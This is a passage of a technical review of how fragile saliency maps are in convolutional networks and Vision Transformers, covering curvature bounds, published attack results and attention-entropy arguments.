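An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε maximizes w·δ by choosing δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ), which makes each term wᵢδᵢ equal to ε|wᵢ|. The sum is then w·δ = ε Σ|wᵢ|, or ε times the ℓ1 norm of w.

This norm can be large even when w has unit length. If all d weights have the same size, each is 1/√d, and their absolute values add up to √d. The norm is then about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, where d = 150,528, and about 55 for a 32 by 32 colour image. If the signs of δ are random instead of matched to those of w, the contributions mostly cancel and w·δ is typically about ε. On the larger image, a perturbation with matched signs therefore has a few hundred times the effect of random noise with the same ε.

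Equal weights are the extreme case, though. If a few pixels have nearly all the weight, the ℓ1 norm is small regardless of the image's size.

The argument also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that φ′ and φ″ don't depend on the dimension, because the inputs and the weights have fixed length. But if images had a fixed length, a typical pixel value would shrink as 1/√d. A perturbation budget set as a fraction of that value would shrink with it and cancel the growth. The argument works better when pixels keep the same range at every image size, as on the 0 to 255 scale, and w·x stays moderate.

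The one-layer model explains how a small ε can have a large effect on the gradient, but not how credit moves from one part of the image to another. In this model, the relative change is the same for every pixel, so the whole map gets brighter or dimmer by the same factor. Once the scores are scaled to sum to one, as Ghorbani and colleagues do in their attacks, the map does not change. Moving credit between parts of the image requires at least two weighted sums whose contributions change at different rates.

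### Different directions for the map and the score

In the one-layer model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the score most. If this held for deep networks, it would be hard to attack the map without changing the prediction.

In the two-pixel example, the score and the map can change independently. Adding 0.02 to both pixels raises the score by 0.02 but does not change the gradient. Moving the pixels in opposite directions can reverse the map while the score stays the same.

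Ghorbani and colleagues show the same thing for a network with one hidden layer, S = Σⱼ vⱼφ(wⱼ·x). Here

∇S = Σⱼ vⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ

Hδ = Σⱼ vⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x) (wⱼ·δ) wⱼ

This analysis assumes the weight vectors wⱼ are perpendicular to each other. The score rises fastest along the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the weight vectors. The gradient itself changes fastest along just one of them, the one with the largest |vⱼφ″(wⱼ·x)| × ‖wⱼ‖². These two directions can be far apart. If 100 hidden units contribute equally to the gradient, it makes an angle of about 84 degrees with each of their weight vectors.

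They then measured the angle between the fragile directions of the map and of the prediction for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using their CIFAR-10 network retrained with softplus in place of ReLU. They take the distribution of angles as evidence that the two directions can be orthogonal. They also plot the same comparison for influence functions on 200 flower images.

Two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular in a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has input values. The measured right angle is therefore best read as showing only that the two directions are largely unrelated. That is enough for an attacker, who needs only a direction that changes the map a lot and the score a little. The score can change without changing the label, as long as no other class overtakes the predicted one.

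### The surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) put the argument in geometric terms. All images for which the network gives the predicted class the same output form a surface in image space, like a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to the contour line.

An attack on the map that holds the output fixed moves the image along the surface. If the surface is flat, the perpendicular points the same way everywhere and the map can't change. If the surface curves sharply, the perpendicular can change direction a lot within a short distance, and the map with it.

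The principal curvatures measure how sharply the surface bends. At each point there is a set of perpendicular directions along the surface, and each principal curvature is the rate at which the perpendicular turns as one moves in one of these directions. For a circle of radius r, the curvature is 1/r. Let λmax be the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere in the region, and let n be the gradient scaled to unit length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels as it was. The theorem is that, for two images p and q,

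‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λmax| × dist(p, q) ≤ βC × dist(p, q)

where dist(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. It holds under these assumptions:

- The network uses softplus activations with parameter β.
- The output for the predicted class is exactly the same at p and q.
- Both images lie in a small ball around p, and the part of the surface inside that ball is connected.
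- The length of the gradient never falls below some positive number c on that part of the surface.

The proof starts by bounding the Hessian. Softplus has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most β/4. Working through the layers, Dombrowski and colleagues find that the norm of the Hessian is at most β times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. The curvature of the surface is, up to sign, the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface and divided by the length of the gradient. Because of this division, the gradient must not get too short, and C contains a division by c. The last step adds up how much the perpendicular turns along the shortest path.

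This explanation is therefore the same as Ghorbani and colleagues', except that it leaves out the map's brightness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) makes the connection explicit and treats the Hessian and the curvature as equivalent up to normalisation.

The two-pixel example shows when the theorem is useful. With β = 1, the largest curvature is 0.71 and the path is 0.028 long, which gives a bound of 0.020. The unit gradient actually changes by 0.020. With β = 100, the largest curvature is 71 and the path along the surface is 0.031 long, which gives a bound of 2.2. This bound is uninformative because two unit vectors can never be more than 2 apart. The true change is 1.2.

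For real images, the first bound easily becomes too loose to be useful. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by 8 steps out of 255, the perturbation has a total length of about 12, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The path along the surface is at least that long, so the bound gives no useful limit once the largest curvature exceeds about 0.16, the curvature of a circle of radius 6. On a strongly curved surface, the path can also be much longer than the straight line, so two images that look alike may be far apart along the surface, which is the distance that matters for the map.

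The second bound, βC, is usually much looser still, because C contains products of weight norms over all the layers. If six layers each have a norm of 5, the largest of these products is 5¹², or about 240 million. By comparison, the 2020 paper reports a Hessian norm of about 504 for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with β = 10. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar product in an appendix, but they call their calculation suggestive rather than conclusive because bounds of this kind are rarely tight.

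Under the second bound, reducing β reduces the limit on the change proportionally if the weights stay the same. This is the basis for smoothing the network's activations as a remedy.

### Do networks with lower curvature have more stable maps?

The bounds are upper limits, so they don't show whether curvature predicts how much maps change in practice. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this fairly directly in their 2020 paper. They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in many ways, estimated the norm of each network's Hessian, and added random noise to all 10,000 test images. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the plain gradient maps before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

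| Training | Hessian norm | Correlation of maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 504 | 0.34 | 85.6% |
| β = 1 | 59 | 0.61 | 85.6% |
| β = 5, moderate weight decay | 60 | 0.53 | 88.8% |
| β = 10, weak curvature penalty | 57 | 0.60 | 85.7% |
| β = 10, strong weight decay | 9.5 | 0.64 | 86.1% |
| β = 10, stronger curvature penalty | 8.5 | 0.84 | 85.6% |

(Weight decay keeps the weights small during training. The curvature penalty pushes down the Hessian norm directly.)

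Three of these networks reached a Hessian norm close to 60 through different training methods, and their maps are about equally stable. This is good evidence that curvature itself affects stability, rather than some side effect of one training method. Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, since the least and most stable networks are equally accurate.

The last two rows fit less well. Their Hessian norms are similar, but the correlations are 0.64 and 0.84. One likely reason is that strong weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. As in the theorem, how much the gradient's direction changes depends on the ratio of the two, so a small Hessian does less to keep the direction stable when the gradient is also small.

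All of these figures are for random noise. An attacker would look for the directions in which the gradient turns fastest, but a Hessian norm combines all directions into one number. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature separately along the principal directions of the boundary between two classes in CIFAR-10 networks. At every point they examined, the boundary bent toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvatures were notably larger within the set of directions that a prediction attack had found than within random sets of directions. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, most of all in the attack directions.

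This fits the gap between chosen and random perturbations in the attack experiments, but the evidence is indirect. The boundary is the surface where two classes have equal scores, whereas the theorem concerns the surface of constant output that passes through the image. Paiton and colleagues also chose their directions to change the class, not the map.

### Maps and networks outside the theorem

The theorem covers only the plain gradient. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation use their own rules to pass scores backward, so their maps are not perpendicular to the surface. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues left extending the theorem to these methods for future work, but they expected similar results because their attacks and smoothing also worked on these methods.

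The 2020 measurements only partly support the curvature explanation. Under the same 2.5% noise, the ordinary ReLU network's maps had a correlation of 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for relevance propagation. In a network trained for low curvature, all five rose, to between 0.73 and 0.98, so curvature seems to have some effect on propagation-based maps too. But a theory of the plain gradient doesn't explain why relevance propagation was already very stable under noise in the high-curvature network. Stability under noise also doesn't rule out a successful attack, since the 2019 attack could replace these maps with a chosen target.

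The theorem also does not cover exact ReLU networks, because the bound βC becomes infinite as softplus approaches ReLU. The intuition still applies, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the fragility of ReLU networks to jumps in the map between linear pieces, where the prediction barely changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two ReLU units:

S = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

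At (0, −0.01) only the second unit is active, and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71). At (0.005, 0) both are active and the gradient is (1.41, 0). The score is 0.0071 at both points. But the absolute value of the second pixel's gradient has fallen from 0.71, equal to the first pixel's, to zero.

For fully connected ReLU networks, the number of kinks that the image crosses as it moves along the surface takes the place of curvature. The weights limit how much the gradient can jump at each kink, so fewer kinks and smaller weights mean a smaller possible change. Calculating this limit for a particular attack would require knowing how many kinks lie on the path.

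How a map can change also depends on which output it explains. Mehrpanah and colleagues compute their maps from the logarithm of the class probability instead of the class score. The log-probability is the score minus ln Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ), a term that has the same form as the two-pixel function with β = 1 and is curved even where all the scores are linear. These maps can therefore change gradually within a single linear piece of a ReLU network, and an attacker can follow their derivative without first replacing ReLU with softplus.

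The theorem applies even less to attention-based maps. Raw attention and attention rollout use no derivative of the class score, so a flat output surface doesn't guarantee that they are stable. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, how much these maps can change depends on how evenly the attention is spread over the patches.

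## Are the saliency maps of Vision Transformers fragile too?

The saliency maps of Vision Transformers are fragile too, at least when they are computed from gradients. Small changes to an image can alter these maps a lot while barely changing the network's confidence. There is less evidence on Vision Transformers than on convolutional networks, and the least on attention-based maps. Stability research still often leaves Transformers out. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) covers only convolutional networks and lists Transformers as an important next step.

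Many published attacks on Vision Transformers also change the predicted class. A saliency map ought to change when the predicted class does, so these attacks should be considered separately from attacks that change only the map.

### Gradient-based maps

The most direct comparison is in *eXIAA*, where Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo attacked a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, the base-size Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the test images came from 500 classes. The attacker sees the predictions and saliency maps but not the weights, and in a single step blends faint traces of a photograph of the network's second-choice class into the original image. The baseline was Gaussian noise.

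Pesce and colleagues measure how much the attack changes a map by adding up the absolute changes in score over all pixels and dividing by the total absolute score of the original map. The table gives this ratio as a percentage for three kinds of map. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several references. In every row, the attack uses the top tenth of the second photograph's positively scored values.

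| Map | Blending strength | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3% | 48.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 | 23.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3% | 40.7 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3% | 37.6 | 35.4 | 71.9 | 31.5 |
| Plain gradient | 15% | 75.9 | 68.5 | 111.9 | 66.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 15% | 84.8 | 79.9 | 99.2 | 52.9 |
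| DeepLIFT SHAP | 15% | 76.6 | 73.6 | 153.7 | 94.5 |

The blending strength limits how much each pixel can change. At 3%, the limit is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the same as in the truck example. At 15%, it is about 38 steps, which people may well notice.

Pesce and colleagues conclude that the Vision Transformer is more vulnerable than the convolutional network. At 15%, this holds for all three maps. Only the 3% setting in the table matches the usual perturbation budget. There, the plain gradient maps change about equally on both networks, integrated gradients change slightly less on the Transformer, and only DeepLIFT SHAP changes clearly more on the Transformer. This large gap may arise because DeepLIFT's Rescale rule suits an activation function with one input and one output, whereas attention multiplies several learned quantities together. If so, part of the difference comes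 from applying the method to a network it wasn't designed for.

On the ResNet-18, the attack changed the maps barely more than noise did. When it used only the top 1% of values at 3% strength, it changed them less than noise did for integrated gradients (14.0 against 17.5) and DeepLIFT SHAP (11.5 against 15.1). On the ViT-B/16, the attack at 3% strength changed the maps two to three times as much as noise did. Noise disturbed the Transformer's gradient maps less than the ResNet's, but the attack disturbed them about as much or more. A test with noise alone would probably have made the Transformer's maps look more stable.

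Confidence in the original class changed by about 1 percentage point on average at 3% strength and by 5 to 7 points at 15%. The average change was below 5 points in most settings. The attack does not reject images whose predicted label changes, so these small shifts are the main evidence that the predicted class stayed the same, and that evidence is good at 3% strength but weaker at 15%.

Another problem is that the measure counts changes of scale. Suppose a map of four pixels goes from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The relative importance of the pixels is the same, but the measured change is 100%. Reversing the original map to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) gives a change of only 80%. The 153.7% for DeepLIFT SHAP could therefore mean that the scores moved to other pixels, that they all grew, or both.

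*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) computes the share of pixels whose importance provably survives every perturbation up to a given size. For gradient-based maps, this share was low on a ViT-B/16 and similarly low on four convolutional networks. RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image and uses no gradients, did well on both types of network. A low share doesn't show that a harmful perturbation exists, since the proof may be too weak to rule one out. Still, these results give no reason to think that gradient-based maps are much safer on a Transformer.

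### Maps that compare patches with words

The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. The same comparison yields a saliency map by scoring each patch on how similar its vector is to the vector of a word such as "bench". The map uses no gradients and doesn't display attention weights.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked these maps on CLIP models with three Vision Transformer encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14). The attack needs gradients, which anyone can compute because CLIP's weights are public, although the paper describes the attacker as having limited access. In one example, the map shifts to highlight an unrelated part of the scene while the prediction stays "bench".

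Their main measure is the intersection-over-union of the top patches before and after the attack. It was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k (two collections of everyday photographs with captions). These numbers sound more dramatic than they are. If both maps have the same number of top patches, the share that stays on top is

top-k intersection = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

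On average, the attack changed these saliency maps only partly. After the attack, 62% to 71% of the top patches remained among the top patches on ImageNet, 71% to 76% on MS-COCO, and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k. In another set of runs, the rank correlation over all patches was still 0.77 to 0.84 when the attack targeted the same encoder used to generate it.

The attack includes a penalty meant to keep the predicted class the same, but it is unclear whether the class did stay the same. The largest change in any class probability was 0.004 on ImageNet for ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and it rounded to zero in every other case. When Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary prediction attacks for comparison, those that changed the class moved the largest probability by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The probabilities are evidently so close together that a tiny shift can put another class on top, which means a change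 of 0.004 can't show that the label stayed the same.

The results on MS-COCO are more convincing because the overlap fell below 0.62 for all three encoders while the probabilities changed by less than 0.0005. For ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, the map also changed clearly (0.55), while the change in probability rounds to zero.

There are other reasons for caution:

- Babadi and Karimipour define the overlap on the map for a target concept, such as "ground". A map attack in the usual sense changes the map for the predicted class.
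- The comparison attacks are all prediction attacks. Without random noise of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of the change in top patches any small disturbance would have caused.
- In a test of the attack's components, the full version left an overlap of 0.79. A version without the main map-changing term left 0.72, which is a larger change. The text describes this as minimal change, which has the measure backwards. That version still included a term that acts on individual patches, which may explain the result.

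A perturbation made for one encoder can affect another. Perturbations made on ViT-B/32 left an overlap of 0.58 on that encoder, 0.59 on ViT-B/16 and 0.63 on ViT-L/14. Perturbations made on ViT-L/14 transferred weakly, leaving an overlap of 0.78 on ViT-B/16 and 0.86 on ViT-B/32. An attacker might therefore succeed without knowing exactly which encoder a service runs, though so far perturbations have transferred well only between some pairs of encoders.

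### Attention-based maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues come closest to a map attack on attention itself. They trained Transformers from scratch and searched for small perturbations that changed raw attention, rollout and related maps. They scaled each map to length 1, so that a change in overall size doesn't count, and reported the distance between the maps before and after the attack. Rollout scores are never negative, so the distance for rollout can range from 0 to about 1.41.

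Attention-based maps can be almost unaffected in one setting and change drastically in another. Rollout changed by an average of 0.12 on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), 0.41 on STL10 (96 by 96 images) and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. On the same three datasets, raw attention from the last layer changed by 0.14, 0.23 and 0.91, and a map that weights attention by its gradients, based on the work of Chefer and colleagues, changed by 0.03, 0.44 and 1.01.

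The size of the images probably explains part of this. The attack always allows a total perturbation length of 1, on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an Imagenette image, that is about 0.003 standard deviations per value, well under one brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is about 0.018, or seven times as much. The CIFAR-10 and STL10 experiments also used a smaller Transformer, so these figures can't separate the effect of the network from that of the perturbation allowed per value.

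It is also unclear how often the predicted class stayed the same. The search penalises changes in the classes' log-probabilities, but with a weight of only 0.0001, so even a small gain in changing the map can easily outweigh the penalty.

Rollout maps can stay nearly the same even under an attack on the predicted class. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reports the average Pearson correlation between rollout maps before and after such attacks on DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer. It was 0.92 for an attack on the pixels, 0.87 for one on the magnitude of the image's frequencies, and 0.89 for one on their phase. The changes to the image were typically less than one brightness step per pixel. None of these attacks tried to move the map, so the correlations don't measure how far an attack designed to do so could move it.

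Highly stable maps aren't necessarily useful, either. Rollout gives the same map for every class, so it may be unable to show that the prediction has changed. If evenly spread attention makes these maps stable, as Mehrpanah and colleagues argue, a very stable map may also be nearly flat and tell the user very little.

The published research still has large gaps. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten map methods used on ViT and DeiT models. Four of them propagate relevance backward through the network: three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and the full Transformer Attribution method. There seem to be no published attacks that target any of these four maps while keeping a Vision Transformer's predicted class fixed. The same appears to be true of attention-based maps on Swin, a widely used Transformer that computes attention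 within small windows of the image. These gaps matter because a class-specific map such as Transformer Attribution is more useful than rollout for checking a prediction.

### Attacks that also change the class

An early result about attention comes from a different kind of attack. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) replaced a single 16 by 16 patch, about 0.5% of the image, with pixels chosen to make the classifier fail. They did not limit how much those pixels could change, so the patch is visible.

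One such patch changed the class on 61.5% of images for DeiT-small and on 30.6% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. With four patches, the rates were 100% and 87.2%. Gu and colleagues trained both networks with the same settings, so this is a fairly clean comparison of architectures.

The patch also shifted the DeiT's saliency map toward itself. In the plain gradient map for the true class, the patch received 1.98% of the total score on DeiT-small and 0.42% on the ResNet-50. An even spread over the 196 patches would give each 0.51%. The patch contained the map's highest-scoring pixel in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on the ResNet-50. Rollout pictures for the DeiT show the same shift.

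These numbers aren't evidence that the DeiT's maps are fragile. The patch changed the prediction, so a map that marks the patch is arguably right. If anything, the ResNet's map is more puzzling, because it hardly changed even though the patch often fooled that network too. Gu and colleagues computed gradients for both the true class and the wrong one, so the DeiT result isn't just a switch from explaining one class to explaining another, but the network's output had still changed.

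They also damaged patches with natural corruptions. In their examples, rollout gave the damaged patches less weight, but the DeiT still classified the images correctly. This change in the map also seems appropriate, because the damaged patches no longer carry the same information.

Later attacks combine the two aims. A-SAGE, the method in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, forces a wrong class and distorts the attention map at the same time. Images built to fool the Transformer CaiT-S also fooled ViT-B in 79.4% of cases and ResNet-50 in 49.7%. Hu and colleagues also report how Vision Transformer maps hold up under attack, but their attack targets the prediction.

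*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (2025) presents the reverse of a map attack. Its method, AdViT, makes ViT, DeiT, Swin and T2T-ViT models predict the wrong class while the map still looks normal. This is at least as dangerous as a map attack for someone who checks the map to catch wrong predictions. The map can stay the same when it should change, and no stability score can detect that failure.

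### Are Vision Transformers more fragile than convolutional networks?

The published results conflict, so it doesn't seem safe to say that either architecture has more fragile maps. Pesce and colleagues found larger map changes on the ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-18, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a plain-gradient sensitivity of 0.61 for a ResNet-50 and only 0.11 for a ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. The order in the second study reverses on STL10, with 0.27 for a ResNet-34 and 0.69 for a small Transformer, and the two types are close on CIFAR-10, at 0.35 and 0.29.

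Much of the conflict could come from the studies' different measures of change. Pesce and colleagues count every change in the scores, including changes of scale, while Mehrpanah and colleagues count only changes in the map's direction. If an attack doubled every score, the change would be 100% by the first measure and 0% by the second.

This matters most for DeepLIFT. In *eXIAA*, the Transformer did worst on DeepLIFT SHAP, yet on Imagenette the sensitivity of ordinary DeepLIFT was 0.01 for the Transformer and 0.10 for the ResNet-50. Both results would occur if the attribution scores grew without moving to other pixels. This is only a guess, since neither study reports both measures for the same maps, but it would be easy to check.

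The attacks also differ. On Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues allow a much smaller change to the image than even the weakest setting in *eXIAA*, and they search for it with 10 gradient steps. A saliency map could be stable under very small changes and still vary a lot under larger ones. A short search may also miss the worst perturbation, and may do so more often on one architecture than on the other.

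The two studies agree more closely on random noise. In both, the plain gradient map changed less on the Transformer than on the convolutional network, with changes of 24% versus 40% at the weakest setting in *eXIAA* and 0.05 versus 0.23 on Imagenette. If the architectures really differ, a Transformer's gradient maps may be more robust to random noise but no more robust to adversarial perturbations.

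**Training data** is another likely cause. The networks in *eXIAA* were trained on all of ImageNet, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on much smaller datasets. Vision Transformers generally need more data than convolutional networks, and on STL10 they didn't train reliably, so the high sensitivity there may reflect a poorly trained network. Even on Imagenette, the Transformer reached only 67% accuracy, compared with 77% for the ResNet-50.

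According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that Vision Transformers were more robust to prediction attacks often rested on comparisons of large, heavily pretrained Transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Under controlled conditions, convolutional networks could match or beat Transformers against strong attacks. Gu and colleagues found that the choice of normalisation also affects robustness considerably, so they trained the models in each pair identically. The comparison in *eXIAA* has no such control, and its ViT-B/16 has several times as many parameters as its ResNet-18.

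**The activation function** may matter more than whether a network uses convolution or attention. ResNets normally use ReLU, whose kinks can make a gradient map change abruptly. Vision Transformers normally use GELU, which is smooth and should make their maps more stable regardless of attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues used ReLU in their baseline Transformer, so GELU can't explain the gap between 0.61 and 0.11. But when they trained both networks with smooth activations, softplus in the ResNet-50 and GELU in the ViT-B/16, the gap almost disappeared, with sensitivities of 0.10 and 0.07.

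## Why do attention weights respond to attack differently from gradients?

Low input curvature helps keep gradient-based maps stable, but it doesn't stabilize raw attention or rollout. Both are built from softmax weights, which sum to one in each row. A patch can gain attention only if other patches lose it, so how much the map can change depends on how much weight a few patches can hold.

Suppose three patches have attention scores of 3, 1 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If an attack swaps the first two scores, the weights move by 0.96 in ℓ2 distance. With scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and the same swap moves them by only 0.10.

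Doubts about attention maps began with language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that quite different attention weights often gave nearly the same output, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that these substitute weights lose some of what the model had learned. Those experiments kept the input fixed, whereas an attack on an attention map can change the weights only by changing the image.

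### A ceiling set by entropy

Attention entropy measures how evenly a row of weights p is spread:

Ent(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when one patch has all the weight and ln N when N patches share it equally. In the example, the first set of weights has an entropy of 0.67 and the second 1.09, just below the maximum of 1.10 for three patches.

Mehrpanah and colleagues generalized this in May 2026. By their Proposition 2, the largest change an attack can make to a layer's attention falls as the layer's minimum attainable entropy rises.

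The original and attacked maps both belong to the set of attention maps whose entropy lies between that minimum and the entropy of perfectly even attention, so the distance between them can't exceed the largest distance between any two maps in the set. Raising the minimum can only remove maps from the set, so this largest distance can't increase. When the minimum equals the entropy of perfectly even attention, the set contains only the perfectly even map, and the attack can't change it.

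With two patches, if the entropy can't fall below 0.50, the most uneven weights possible are 0.80 and 0.20, and swapping them moves the map by 0.85. If the entropy can't fall below 0.69, which is almost the maximum, the weights can't be much more uneven than 0.55 and 0.45, and the largest move is about 0.14.

However, the proof is weaker than the proposition because it shows only that an upper limit on the change falls, not that the change itself does. It also doesn't use the perturbation budget ε, so the collection can include maps that the layer would produce only for images that look nothing like the one under attack.

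The argument also assumes a fixed number of tokens. An entropy of 4 means nearly even attention over 64 patches, where the maximum is 4.16, but less even attention over 196 patches, where the maximum is 5.28. A Vision Transformer that resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels meets the assumption. For inputs of varying size, the analysis would have to account for how the number of tokens affects attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that if the tokens stay within a bounded region, the sensitivity of an attention layer's output grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of patches and so could double this limit. If the tokens are unbounded, the sensitivity has no limit, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) showed in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*.

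### How a higher learning rate can lower the entropy

A higher learning rate tends to make gradient-based maps more stable, because it steers training toward networks with lower input curvature. But it can enlarge the weights that produce queries and keys. Larger queries and keys give larger scores, which let softmax concentrate the attention, as when the scores go from (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) to (3, 1, 1).

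Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, worked out how low the entropy can go. For T tokens, they proved that each row satisfies

Ent ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)b) + s√(T(T − 1)) b / (1 + (T − 1)b)

where b = exp(−s√(T/(T − 1))). Here s is a limit on the size of the scores, which grows with the query and key weights and with the tokens themselves. The entropy is lowest when one token has a high score and all the others share the same low one. For the 197 tokens of a ViT-B/16, the formula gives a minimum of 5.28 at s = 1, 3.67 at s = 5 and 0.09 at s = 10. The fall is eventually exponential, so a moderate increase in the weights can remove most of the protection that Proposition 2 offers.

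Some inputs and weights reach this minimum, but the theorem doesn't imply that an attacker can find such an input close to a given photograph.

Attention entropy can collapse or fall gradually. When Zhai and colleagues doubled the default learning rate of a well-tuned Vision Transformer, the entropy dropped to nearly zero in every layer and training diverged. In the networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained on Imagenette, the first layer's average entropy was 5.3 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 4.0 at 0.45. An entropy of 4.0 corresponds to even attention over about 55 patches, so even at the higher rate the first layer was far from attending to a single patch.

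### The test with softmax and kernel attention

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the proposition by training ViT-B/16 networks on Imagenette at different learning rates and attacking the maps of 500 images per rate. With softmax attention, the layers whose entropy was farther from the maximum changed more under attack.

A further experiment replaced softmax(QKᵀ) with φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ, where φ is a simple elementwise function such as GELU. The weights in this unnormalised kernel attention don't have to sum to one, so one patch can gain weight without the others losing any, and Proposition 2 no longer applies. With normalised kernel weights, the results looked much like those for softmax, which suggests that the normalisation matters more than the exponential function inside softmax.

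The table compares networks trained at a low learning rate of 0.001 and a high one of 0.1. The high-rate networks used 0.01 for the final classifier, because a single high rate made training unstable. Two of the maps are new here. The attention mean averages the attention matrices over the layers. Attention flow, also from Abnar and Zuidema, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each patch to the output. The rows for the maps give the average distance between the original and attacked maps, with each map again scaled to length 1.

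| Map | Softmax, low rate | Softmax, high rate | Kernel, low rate | Kernel, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Attention mean | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Average entropy | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.66 | 4.22 |

With softmax, the high rate roughly tripled the change in rollout and doubled the change in attention flow, but it made the plain gradient maps of the same architecture more stable. Raw attention, which uses only the last layer, didn't get worse. The mean, rollout and flow also include the early layers, where the entropy fell.

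With kernel attention, the high rate made raw attention, rollout and flow more stable, left the mean unchanged, and made the gradient-weighted map less stable. The gradient-weighted map multiplies attention by gradients, so a theory of attention alone can't predict its behavior.

These results don't mean that kernel attention gives more stable maps than softmax. At the low learning rate, softmax did better on four of the five maps. With each at its better learning rate, kernel attention does better only on attention flow, by 0.15 to 0.19. The kernel networks also used GELU in their feed-forward layers, while the softmax networks used ReLU, so comparing learning rates within each half of the table is cleaner than comparing the two halves.

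The improvement also depends on the choice of φ. Mehrpanah and colleagues found it only with GELU, and not with ReLU, softplus, a shifted exponential function called ELU+1, or cosine similarity. With ELU+1 and cosine similarity, more concentrated attention was again associated with larger changes. They cannot yet explain why such similar functions behave so differently. They conclude that removing the normalisation is necessary but not sufficient.

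Even "necessary" seems too strong. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate made three of the five softmax maps more stable, and the change in raw attention fell from 0.91 to 0.00. On STL10, kernel attention didn't reliably help. The high rate raised the change in rollout there from 0.12 to 0.61, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data.

All of these networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for Transformers pretrained on ImageNet or larger datasets. Adopting kernel attention in such models would take a lot of compute because it can't reuse their pretrained weights.

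### Average entropy is not minimum entropy

The CIFAR-10 results also show a gap between the theory and the measurements. The softmax network trained at the low rate had an average entropy of 4.1588, and the maximum for 64 patches is 4.1589, so its attention was almost perfectly even. Yet the attack changed raw attention by 0.91, which is possible only if the attack concentrated the attention. This happens in one of the Imagenette examples, where nearly all of the last layer's attention is on a single patch after the attack.

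Proposition 2 concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach, which the average entropy over a set of images doesn't reveal. A more direct test would search for the lowest entropy within the perturbation budget around each image and check whether that number predicts the change in the map.

Averaging entropy over rows can also hide changes in the raw attention map. Zhai and colleagues define a layer's entropy as the mean over all its rows, but raw attention uses only the class token's row. If that row put all its weight on one patch while the other 196 rows stayed even, the layer's entropy would fall by only about 0.03.

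### Concentrated attention can also be hard to move

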